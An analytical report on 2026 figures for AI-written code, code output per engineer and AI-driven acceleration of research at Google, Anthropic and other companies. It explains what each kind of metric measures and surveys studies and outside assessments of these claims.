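# AI-written code and engineering speedups at frontier AI companies: what the figures measure

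## Four quantities behind the claims: authorship, volume, productivity and research progress

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, also use those models to write their own software. Since about 2024 they have published figures on how much of their code AI writes and how much faster their staff work with it. These figures are large but do not all measure the same thing.

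Four claims from 2026 concern different quantities. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. In June, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The same essay covered a March poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much as they would have without it. On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on capabilities and safety tests published with the model, reported that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

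Within about half a year, one company reported eight times the code, four times the work and no sustained doubling of progress. These figures can be consistent because they measure different quantities. The table gives the name that the rest of this report uses for each quantity.

| Quantity | Definition | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Code share | Percentage of new code that a company attributes to AI, under its own counting rule | AI-written with human-written code, in the same period |
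| Output multiple | Code or pull requests per engineer, divided by the figure for an earlier base period | Now with then |
| Uplift | How many times more useful work a person does with AI than without it | A person's work with what the same person would have done without AI |
| AI-attributable acceleration | How many times faster AI capabilities advance because AI helps to develop them | The actual pace with the pace that human effort alone would have set |

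A company can calculate its code share and output multiple from its own records once it has chosen a counting rule. Nobody can observe uplift or acceleration directly, because both depend on what the staff would have done without AI. That has to be estimated by asking people, running an experiment or extending an old trend.

### How code gets written, reviewed and merged

Software at a large company sits in a shared codebase, a set of files that many people use and change. To change something, an engineer edits a separate copy, runs automated tests and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can read line by line. A reviewer asks for fixes or approves, and the engineer then merges the change, which makes it part of the shared codebase and often of a running product. Much code is never merged, such as the scripts researchers write to plot one result or try an idea once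 and then throw away. A company that counts only merged code will therefore report different numbers from one that counts all code, even if their engineers work the same way.

Faster code generation does not by itself reduce the time people spend on review. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as its staff pushed more code, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge.

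"AI-written" also covers very different ways of working. Autocomplete, the older tool, suggests the next few words or lines as the engineer types, and she accepts or ignores them. She has already decided what the code should do. With a chatbot, she describes the snippet she wants and pastes in the answer. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, starts from a goal in plain words. It finds and edits the relevant files, runs the tests and uses the error messages to try again, sometimes for hours. The engineer sets the task and checks the result. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) draws this contrast at Google, where Pichai described engineers directing autonomous teams of agents.

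An accepted autocomplete suggestion and a feature that an agent built overnight can both count as AI-generated lines in a code share. Pichai did not say how the lines were counted when he gave the 75% figure. Google's share was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, but the two percentages don't separate the growth due to agents from the growth due to more autocomplete suggestions. The difference matters for volume because Anthropic dates the first rise in its engineers' output to 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it.

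### What AI research involves besides code

Anthropic divides the work of building a better model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

A typical research project starts with a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Somebody codes the change, trains a model with it, often a small one, on specialised chips, and compares it with a model trained the old way. The training needs compute (processing capacity), which is scarce because customers want the same chips. Pichai expected just over half of Google's machine-learning compute investment in 2026 to go to its cloud business. Somebody then has to judge whether any gain is real or noise, and whether it will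 hold in a much larger model. Better tools for writing code speed up the coding a great deal, but they help much less with choosing the question, waiting for chips and judging the result.

In an Anthropic project from April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The project is therefore evidence of automation in designing and running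 experiments, but not in choosing the question or testing at larger scale.

### Why one figure can rise without the next

Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines of code a day before she had AI. If AI now writes 75 of those lines and she writes 25, the AI code share is 75% and her output multiple is 1. If she still writes 100 lines and AI adds 300, the share is again 75%, but her output multiple is 4. As long as the human-written volume stays fixed, a code share of *s* implies an output multiple of 1/(1 − *s*), so going from 90% to 95% doubles the amount of code. If AI only replaces typing, the share can reach 95% with no extra code. Google's 75% is compatible with either case.

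More code is not the same as more useful work either. Anthropic calls its own 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since lines measure quantity and not quality. Easier coding also leads to work that nobody would otherwise have done, which this report calls counterfactual work. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four engineer-years gained overstates their value to the company, which presumably would not have assigned anyone to the job for that long. Anthropic tried to exclude such work from its March poll by asking only about the kinds of projects that people would have worked on regardless.

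Faster coding speeds up only part of an engineer's work. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 40% of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster. What used to take a week would then take 64% of a week, with 4% for coding and 60% for everything else, which is an uplift of about 1.6x. Even if coding took no time, the uplift would be only about 1.7x. Computer scientists call this principle, that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, Amdahl's law.

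The same limit applies to a research organisation. If a researcher used to prepare two experiments a week and now prepares ten, but the cluster has room for only three, she prepares five times as many experiments and gets 50% more results. If the third experiment tests a weaker idea than the original two, the gain in knowledge is smaller still.

Some evidence of this gap comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees, and in November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the year since October 2025, however, the benchmark scores of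 Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Part of the difference is probably error in the self-reports, which came from informal polls on Slack. METR treated them as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort and partly because an individual's gain does not equal a company-wide speedup, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

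Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI assistance, such as more chips, more staff or a good idea, which is why the fourth quantity is called "AI-attributable". METR estimated that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and stressed how uncertain that number was. Taken at face value, these figures put the AI-attributable part a little under 2x. METR's central estimate therefore does not flatly contradict Anthropic's September statement, but it is much closer to 2x than a reader of that statement would have guessed.

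### Why the figures matter

If AI speeds up the making of better AI, and the better AI then speeds up the next round by more, progress compounds. The limiting case, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help, is called recursive self-improvement. A steady 2x speedup would produce two years of progress at the old rate in each calendar year. Progress compounds only if the multiple keeps rising, and forecasts of fast and slow AI development differ largely over whether it will. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, placed METR's 2x several months ahead of the timeline in AI 2027, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI comes to automate AI research. He added that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year to full recursive self-improvement. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research,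 had by his account expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Those who expect slower development point to bottlenecks. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely but concedes that research judgement may not improve with more data and compute, and that chips or energy could run short.

### Who publishes the figures

Nearly all of these numbers come from the companies themselves, through earnings calls, interviews, blog posts and system cards. Few come with enough detail for an outsider to repeat the count. Pichai claimed that agents and engineers had finished one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year before, and Semafor remarked that such timings are "pretty impossible to fact-check".

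The companies publishing these figures also sell coding tools. Pichai gave his 75% figure in a post for Google's cloud customers, under a heading that presented Google as "customer zero" for its own technology. Anthropic sells Claude Code. Its product page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), featured a tester's migration of 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, work that "would have taken an engineering team weeks". In the Opus 5.5 system card, published the same day, Anthropic described the model as far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Both statements may well be true, since a migration is a well-specified coding task and research is not.

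A system card has different readers and incentives from a product page. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for automated research, so a high estimate of acceleration that would help advertise a product is a warning sign in a system card. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

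Outside checks remain few, and the companies set many of their terms. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. For the November assessment, METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid handing other developers a roadmap. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

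## Shares of code attributed to AI at Google, Anthropic and other companies

The way a company counts AI-written code can affect the reported share more than a year of model improvements. Google's engineers once published shares of 29% and 71% for the same four weeks, using different counting rules. In late 2025, a fair estimate of Anthropic's share could have been about 50% or close to 90%, depending on whether throwaway scripts were counted.

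### Google's figures from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, Pichai told investors on an earnings call that AI was generating more than a quarter of all new code at Google (McKenna, 2024, *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*). The share was around 30% by April 2025 (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). It reached 50% that autumn and 75% on 22 April 2026, when Pichai described the code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". The share rose by about five percentage points in the first half-year and by 20 to 25 points in each of the next two half-years.

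The word "approved" adds less information than it seems to, because code was also reviewed when people typed it. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by Google staff, describes a single shared repository of billions of lines in which colleagues review each proposed change, or "changelist". Approval shows that somebody looked at the code, but not how much of an AI draft the engineer rewrote first.

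Later descriptions of Google's share were looser. In May 2026 Kini and colleagues wrote that over 75% of Google's code was "written or drafted by AI", a figure they took from public disclosures rather than measuring it themselves. In October Pichai called the percentage "meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every part of the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. If any influence counts, the share is close to 100% and can barely rise further. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still cited the April figure on 21 October.

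Pichai instead said that in the four weeks since Google had launched Argon, its newest Gemini model, engineers had submitted 30% more changelists, and that rollbacks, in which engineers reverse a change after a problem, had fallen by a third. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* cautioned that these numbers do not show how much of the improvement came from AI or whether it will last. Four weeks is a short time to judge a new tool. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier AI editing tool's effect on the number of changelists at Google shrank after the first two months of use, perhaps because the novelty wore off.

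### How Google's engineers counted

Chandra and Tabachnyk, engineers who build Google's coding tools, reported in *AI in software engineering at Google* (June 2024) that AI was helping to complete 50% of code characters. They divided the characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of accepted and manually typed characters, leaving out pasted text.

Four months later Pichai told investors that the share was a little over a quarter. In January 2025, *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* reported 67%, still excluding the pastes. For a while, Google's public figure was less than half the one in its engineering papers.

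Figures that Tabachnyk and colleagues published for a four-week period in March 2025 make the reason fairly clear. Their standard measure, the "fraction of code written by ML" (machine learning), includes pasted text in the denominator, except for whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more. AI's share was 28.7% by that measure and 70.6% with all pastes excluded.

| Date | Share | Denominator | Source |
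|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 50% | Typed and accepted AI characters | Chandra and Tabachnyk |
| October 2024 | Over 25% | "All new code", no rule given | McKenna |
| January 2025 | 67% | Typed and accepted AI characters | *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* |
| March 2025 | 70.6% | Typed and accepted AI characters | Tabachnyk and colleagues |
| March 2025 | 28.7% | Typed, accepted AI and most pasted characters | Tabachnyk and colleagues |
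| April 2025 | Around 30% | No rule given | Kanchwala |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% | "All new code", no rule given | Pichai |
| April 2026 | 75% | "All new code", no rule given | Pichai |

In March, accepted suggestions made up 28.7% of all characters and 70.6% of characters excluding pastes. By these figures, engineers typed about 12% of all characters and pasted about 59%, so pasting was by far the largest source of text.

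An engineer who moves a function from one file to another has written nothing new, which is a reason to leave pasted code out of the total when calculating the AI share. But pasted lines still have to work in their new place, and engineers often copy a block to adapt it. Counting pastes also lowers the AI share when an engineer pastes in a snippet from a chatbot, because the AI-written text is added to the denominator but not the numerator.

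Pichai's early figures fit the rule with pastes much better. He gave around 30% in April 2025, a month after the engineers had measured 28.7% for code completion alone, and Google's other AI coding tools could account for the slightly higher total. This is an inference from the dates and sizes of the figures, since Google didn't publish the rule behind its own.

The later figures are harder to explain with the published formula. If AI had supplied every character that engineers were still typing in March 2025, and they had pasted as much as before, its share would have been only about 41%. To get to 50% and then 75%, engineers must have pasted much less, AI must have produced a lot of code outside the completion tool, or Google must have changed the formula. Coding agents are probably the main explanation. When Google ran a trial of AI models with about 29,000 of its developers in September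 2025, agentic coding was already the major use. But agents edit files directly, and the published formula has no term for text that nobody typed, pasted or accepted as a suggestion. Google must have extended or replaced the formula, and that change could account for some of the rise.

Even when the rule for counting AI-written code stays the same, the share can change for reasons that have little to do with how well a model writes code. Google's completion tool lagged behind fast typists until its engineers began storing recent predictions and reusing them as the typist continued. More suggestions then appeared sooner, and the fraction of code written by AI rose by 41% in relative terms. Tabachnyk and colleagues treat that fraction as a "proxy" for productivity and say that real changes in productivity are harder to measure.

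### From accepted code to useful code

The character rule credits AI when an engineer accepts a suggestion, even if she later deletes it. For example, about 58% of the characters generated by Google's Smart Paste, which adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, remain after 30 minutes. Kini and colleagues argue that, with AI writing or drafting over 75% of the code, submission and survival rates measure engineering value better than AI's share of the code does.

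In a September 2025 trial reported by Kini and colleagues, Google randomly gave developers either its standard Gemini models or Gemini for Google, a version trained further on the company's own code and records. The trial lasted seven working days, and developers were not told which version they had. Accepted code from Gemini for Google survived into final submissions at a 16.8% higher rate, a difference that a count of accepted characters would miss. Kini and colleagues report only the relative change, so readers cannot work out what fraction of accepted code reached the codebase under either model.

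The same share of surviving AI-written code can reflect very different gains, since an 80% share can mean the same volume of code as before or five times as much. In one project, engineers in Google's advertising division had to convert numerical IDs from a 32-bit to a 64-bit format before the 32-bit values ran out. AI fully authored 80% of the code changes in the submitted changelists, and the team estimated that the total time fell by 50% compared with manual methods. AI did not change the number of IDs to convert, so the team saved time instead of producing more code. Time presumably did not fall further because people still had to plan the migration and check and review the changes. In another migration, which moved 5,359 test files to a newer testing framework, engineers committed about 87% of the AI-generated code without modification, and human review was the main bottleneck.

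Line counts are also a poor guide to the value of code. The test migration covered more than 149,000 lines over three months. Another Google system looks for inefficient code and uses the customised model to propose faster versions. It has changed just over 25,000 lines of production code in more than 6,400 commits, and Google estimates that it saves the equivalent of 500,000 processor cores per quarter. The test migration still counts about six times as much in a code share.

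### Anthropic's 80% and its leaders' 90%

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code its staff were merging to production, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but Anthropic explains in a footnote that their estimate also includes scripts and experimental code.

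Anthropic describes the lower number as conservative for two further reasons. Its pipeline for attributing code to Claude misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that no person wrote by hand, such as code that ordinary software generates from a template or specification. The remaining 20% or so is therefore an upper limit on the share that people typed, as long as the pipeline does not attribute human-written lines to Claude.

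A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose staff merge 100 lines and the pipeline attributes 82 to Claude. Of the other 18, Claude wrote four that the pipeline missed, an ordinary program generated six, and people typed eight. Claude's true share is then 86%, or about 91% if auto-generated lines are left out of the total.

Anthropic's figure for output per engineer suggests that corrections of this size are realistic. If the typical engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024, and up to a fifth of it does not come from Claude, that fifth could be as much as 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude are unlikely to type more code than they did before. If they type as much as in 2024, Claude's share would be 87.5%, and if they type less, it would be higher. The comparison is rough because the eightfold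 figure is for a typical engineer and the 80% is for the whole codebase.

Both errors mentioned in Anthropic's footnote lower the figure. The pipeline could also overstate Claude's share by crediting it with a line after an engineer had corrected the part that mattered. Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less often for a year, so this error should be shrinking. Many staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code at Anthropic in late 2025 and is now roughly as good, though not all agree. A line in the 2025 share was therefore probably worth less than a line in the 2026 share.

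### Amodei's prediction and whether it came true

The outcome of an argument about one forecast depended on whether people counted merged code or all code. In a March 2025 interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He expected programmers to still specify what the software should do and make the overall design decisions.

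In September 2025, at the end of that window, Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". He complained that people thought the forecast had failed because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was now writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was "on many teams" but not uniformly. News articles then reported that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic.

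Greenblatt checked the claim that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and concluded that the prediction had not come true. He thought AI was writing about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but that the average across the company was more like 50%. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one counted all code that was of any use, including scripts run once, but he did not think most listeners would take "the code" to mean that.

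He judged the prediction using a fairly generous definition. He read it as a claim about Anthropic, although Amodei had said "the code" without naming a company. He included counterfactual work, such as quickly built web pages for viewing experiment results, as long as it was the kind of work people sometimes do. He excluded code that models write while they are being trained, artificial training data, and probably one-off code that nobody merges. With those exclusions, the question was mostly about merged lines.

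Greenblatt's 50% is also an estimate. He relied on Amodei's interviews, private conversations with Anthropic employees, and another employee's remark at a conference that AI wrote 90% of the code. Greenblatt considered that remark false. Anthropic had not published a count that an outsider could compare with his estimate, which is partly why he wrote the post.

Greenblatt objected less to the missed deadline than to the way Amodei kept suggesting that the forecast had come true without clearly correcting himself. A forecast of "three to six months" implies some chance of taking longer, and Greenblatt read it as giving about a 65% probability of success within six months. Greenblatt argued that Amodei had incentives to look right and to make AI progress look fast, so he put little trust in off-the-cuff remarks, even about a simple percentage. He did believe specific and precise claims in Anthropic's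 system cards, because the company has more ways of catching falsehoods there, and he asked it to publish the share of code written by AI in a similar document and explain what that share included.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay went some way towards this by stating its unit and discussing the errors in a footnote. Greenblatt had guessed in October 2025 that a reasonable version of the prediction would come true 9 to 15 months after March 2025. At 14 months, the official figure for AI's share of merged code was "more than 80%". The real share may have been at or near 90% by then, allowing for attribution gaps and auto-generated lines, but the latest date in Amodei's prediction had passed eight months earlier.

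The prediction was much less accurate if it was about programmers in general. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals who wrote code or managed developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated "or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes. That figure includes code that AI only helped with, so the share it wrote outright was presumably lower. Respondents were also estimating from memory, and EconoTimes noted that no one has measured the share for the whole industry.

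### Results and targets at other companies

Semafor reported that the AI-generated share of code at Snap, which makes Snapchat, reached 65% in April 2026 and that the company immediately cut its planned headcount. Like Google's 75%, the figure comes from the company itself, and Semafor's brief account does not include Snap's counting method.

Meta's widely repeated number is a target, which Semafor described as an aim to reach levels similar to Google's by the middle of 2026. The target is reportedly for 65% of Meta's engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. Because it counts engineers who pass a threshold, it does not translate directly into a share of code. If all engineers committed the same amount of code, Meta could meet the target with an AI share of about 49% if 65% of them just passed the threshold and the rest used no AI. It could also meet the target with a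 share close to 100% if everyone used AI for nearly everything.

Microsoft's best-known figure is a prediction by Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, that AI would generate 95% of all code within five years. It covers the whole industry, so it isn't comparable with the figures Google and Anthropic report for their own staff.

### Pressure to use AI, and dissent at Google

Giving individual engineers a target for AI-written code can raise the share without making anyone faster. An engineer who could fix a line in ten seconds has a reason to ask an agent to do it if her manager is watching the percentage. Greenblatt raised a milder version of this problem at Anthropic, where staff may use Claude as much as possible to learn what it can do and to test the company's product. Anthropic says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write. That removes one incentive to inflate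 the volume of code, but it leaves open how much staff are encouraged to use Claude.

Some Google engineers have disputed the value of the tools behind the 75% figure. In June 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that management was pushing AI hard while many engineers, judging from their own work with it, disagreed about how useful it was. 新浪网's *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, described a gap between the company's publicity and its engineers' practice. A German report, *Google* (2026), covered staff mockery of the company's AI tools alongside Pichai's claim. These second-hand accounts do not show how common the complaints are.

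There are other signs of frustration with Google's tools. The Decoder cited a Business Insider report that some employees at Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, may use Anthropic's Claude Code. The Decoder thought this was probably because Google had no real alternative yet. A DeepMind team is working to close the gap.

But some Google engineers want AI help. In the September 2025 trial, developers whom the company had assigned to the standard Gemini model complained that it felt like a step backwards. It needed many more attempts to get Google's internal build rules and imports right. The developers had come to depend on the AI tool, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get the customised model back.

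## Lines of code and pull requests per engineer

The lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed about constant during the company's first four years. The figure began to climb in 2025, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. Anthropic published these figures in a chart in June 2026 and linked the steepest part of the climb to models that could work alone for longer.

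Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gave the chart's last values as 2.5 times the baseline in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.0 times in the second. Output per engineer more than tripled in half a year. The last value covers an unfinished quarter, and Kwa noted that a simple exponential trend would have passed 10 times the baseline by the end of June.

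### Baselines, averages and Claude's share

Anthropic's essay uses two different baselines for its 8x figure. The main text compares the typical engineer's daily output with 2024, while the introduction says that engineers "on average" ship eight times as much per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Output was flat until 2024, so starting the baseline in 2021 doesn't change it, but including 2025 raises it. For example, if output in 2025 averaged 1.6 times the old level, eight times the 2024 figure would be about seven times the five-year average. The two statements can't both be exact, but the discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty about how much a line of code is worth.

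The difference between "typical" and "on average" could matter more. A few people who run many agents at once can raise the mean while barely changing the median. Anthropic divides by the number of active contributors, meaning anyone who has authored merged code in the past twelve months. A salesperson who merges one small change therefore counts for a year and lowers the average. The average would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, though Kwa thinks that unlikely.

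The 8x figure also has to be consistent with Claude's share of merged code. If that share is 80%, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the 2024 volume, which makes sense only if people type more code than they did in 2024 or if, as the previous section argued, the remainder includes auto-generated files and uncredited Claude lines. If the share is 90%, the remainder is 0.8 times the 2024 volume, which would mean that people write a little less than they did then.

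A similar calculation for late 2025 starts from Greenblatt's estimate that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code. With an output multiple of 2.5, that leaves 1.25 for code from other sources. These rough numbers suggest that this code has stayed fairly close to its 2024 level and that Claude's lines account for nearly all the growth.

### What an added line is worth

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) points out that software-engineering researchers have no agreed measure of productivity. Lines of code are easy to count, but a short fix can be worth more than a long feature. Anthropic itself says the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the gain.

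The value of eight times as much code depends on the quality of the added lines. If the 2024 code has a total value of 1 and an added line is worth *w* times as much as an old one on average, the new total is 1 + 7*w*. That is 8x if the added lines are as good as the old ones, 4.5x at *w* = 0.5, and 1.7x at *w* = 0.1. Value doubles once *w* reaches about 0.14, so the extra code could be quite poor on average and still be worth as much in total as all the 2024 code.

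Nobody has measured *w* at Anthropic, but there are several reasons to think it is below 1. One is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial of AI tools, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without, and their code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing 8 by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 gives 4.4x, which corresponds to a *w* of about 0.48 in the formula. The sample was tiny and the models are now old. Kwa also doubts that longer code explains much of the rise since late 2025, because AI was already writing most of the code by then and newer models don't seem much more verbose, though he says code could become more bloated if researchers stop having time to read it.

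Work that would not have been done without AI also lowers *w*. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. He considers a case in which such code is 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. If all of Anthropic's added lines were like that, total value would have risen by a factor of 1.35 to 2.4.

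Rework also inflates the count, since an agent that merges a bug and then the fix has added lines twice. Deliberate padding is probably a smaller problem at Anthropic, which says it does not reward line counts.

### From more code to more research

Kwa estimates how much an eightfold rise in code would increase research output, given that coding is only part of the job. He starts with a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which research output is *C*^β × *N*^(1−β). Here *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, such as thinking and writing, and β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. He sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If other work gets no faster, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

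An eightfold rise is more than the Amdahl's law example in the first section allows, because that example assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. On that assumption, if half of the time goes on coding, code output can at most double, however fast coding becomes. The larger rise means that Anthropic's staff now produce much more code for each unit of other work.

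How useful that is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well extra code can stand in for other work. Kwa found that the answer hardly changes with σ once one knows that code output rose eightfold:

| σ | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1.0 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2.0 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

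At a low σ, coding must have become extremely fast to produce so much code, leaving people more time for other work. At a high σ, coding has sped up less per hour, but people spend most of their day on it because it is the more productive use of their time. The two effects nearly cancel at 8x, partly by mathematical coincidence.

The estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x if AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. Also correcting for verbosity lowers it to about 1.8x to 2.1x. Kwa's own central estimate is around 2.5x from coding agents alone, and he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

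The weakest assumption is that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Writing code with an agent can be fun, and staff may do too much of it. Kwa's model also conflicts with outside data. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it in software production. With a value that low, the model would require coding to be more than 100 times faster, and staff would spend less than 4% of their time on it. The two elasticities describe different kinds of work, so they need not be equal. But if Anthropic's is close to 0.25, much of its extra code probably has little value.

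### A company that told its engineers to double their output

Anthropic's chart has no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes since 2024. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has better data, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

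Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Pull requests without the label fell from about 21 to about 4 a month per developer, so AI mostly replaced work that people had been doing by hand. If people had kept writing as many without AI as before, a 90% share would have meant a tenfold rise in the total.

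To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using Cursor or Claude Code with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using either tool, and it kept rising with use. At the usage levels of April 2026, their preferred estimate of AI's effect on output was 1.46x. This accounts for roughly half of the total growth, and the rest reflects changes that affected everyone at the company. A looser method gave 1.72x. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, although the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

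Since the company had announced its metric in advance, developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. They apparently did not, as the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Pull requests for new features also grew faster than pull requests overall. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of lines per pull request can change a lot, which is also a reason not to compare Anthropic's 67% rise in merged pull requests directly with its 8x rise in lines.

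The company was close to an ideal place for AI to help, with no limits on spending for AI tools and many new code repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. Frontier AI companies could plausibly exceed that bound, since they have even more capable tools and fairly young codebases. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7x.

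### From lines to releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combining their public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because developers in the same year who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

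The researchers estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

| Measure | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
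| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Gains were smaller for measures closer to a finished product. Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and launching a product. Lines of code, the unit Anthropic uses for its 8x figure, rose by far the most. Anthropic counts only merged lines, which should remove some of the inflation in the count, but a very large increase in lines can clearly accompany a small increase in finished software.

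The size of these effects is less certain than their order. They are averages of each developer's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to people who previously did little. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by 12%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The release figure covers only developers who had published releases before they adopted AI, a much smaller group.

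People also tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two products unrelated to AI, and found that developers made 14% more commits after subscribing to GitHub Pro and 23% more after they began using Docker, a tool for packaging software. These increases are much smaller than the effect of agents, but sizable next to the 36% they found for autocomplete.

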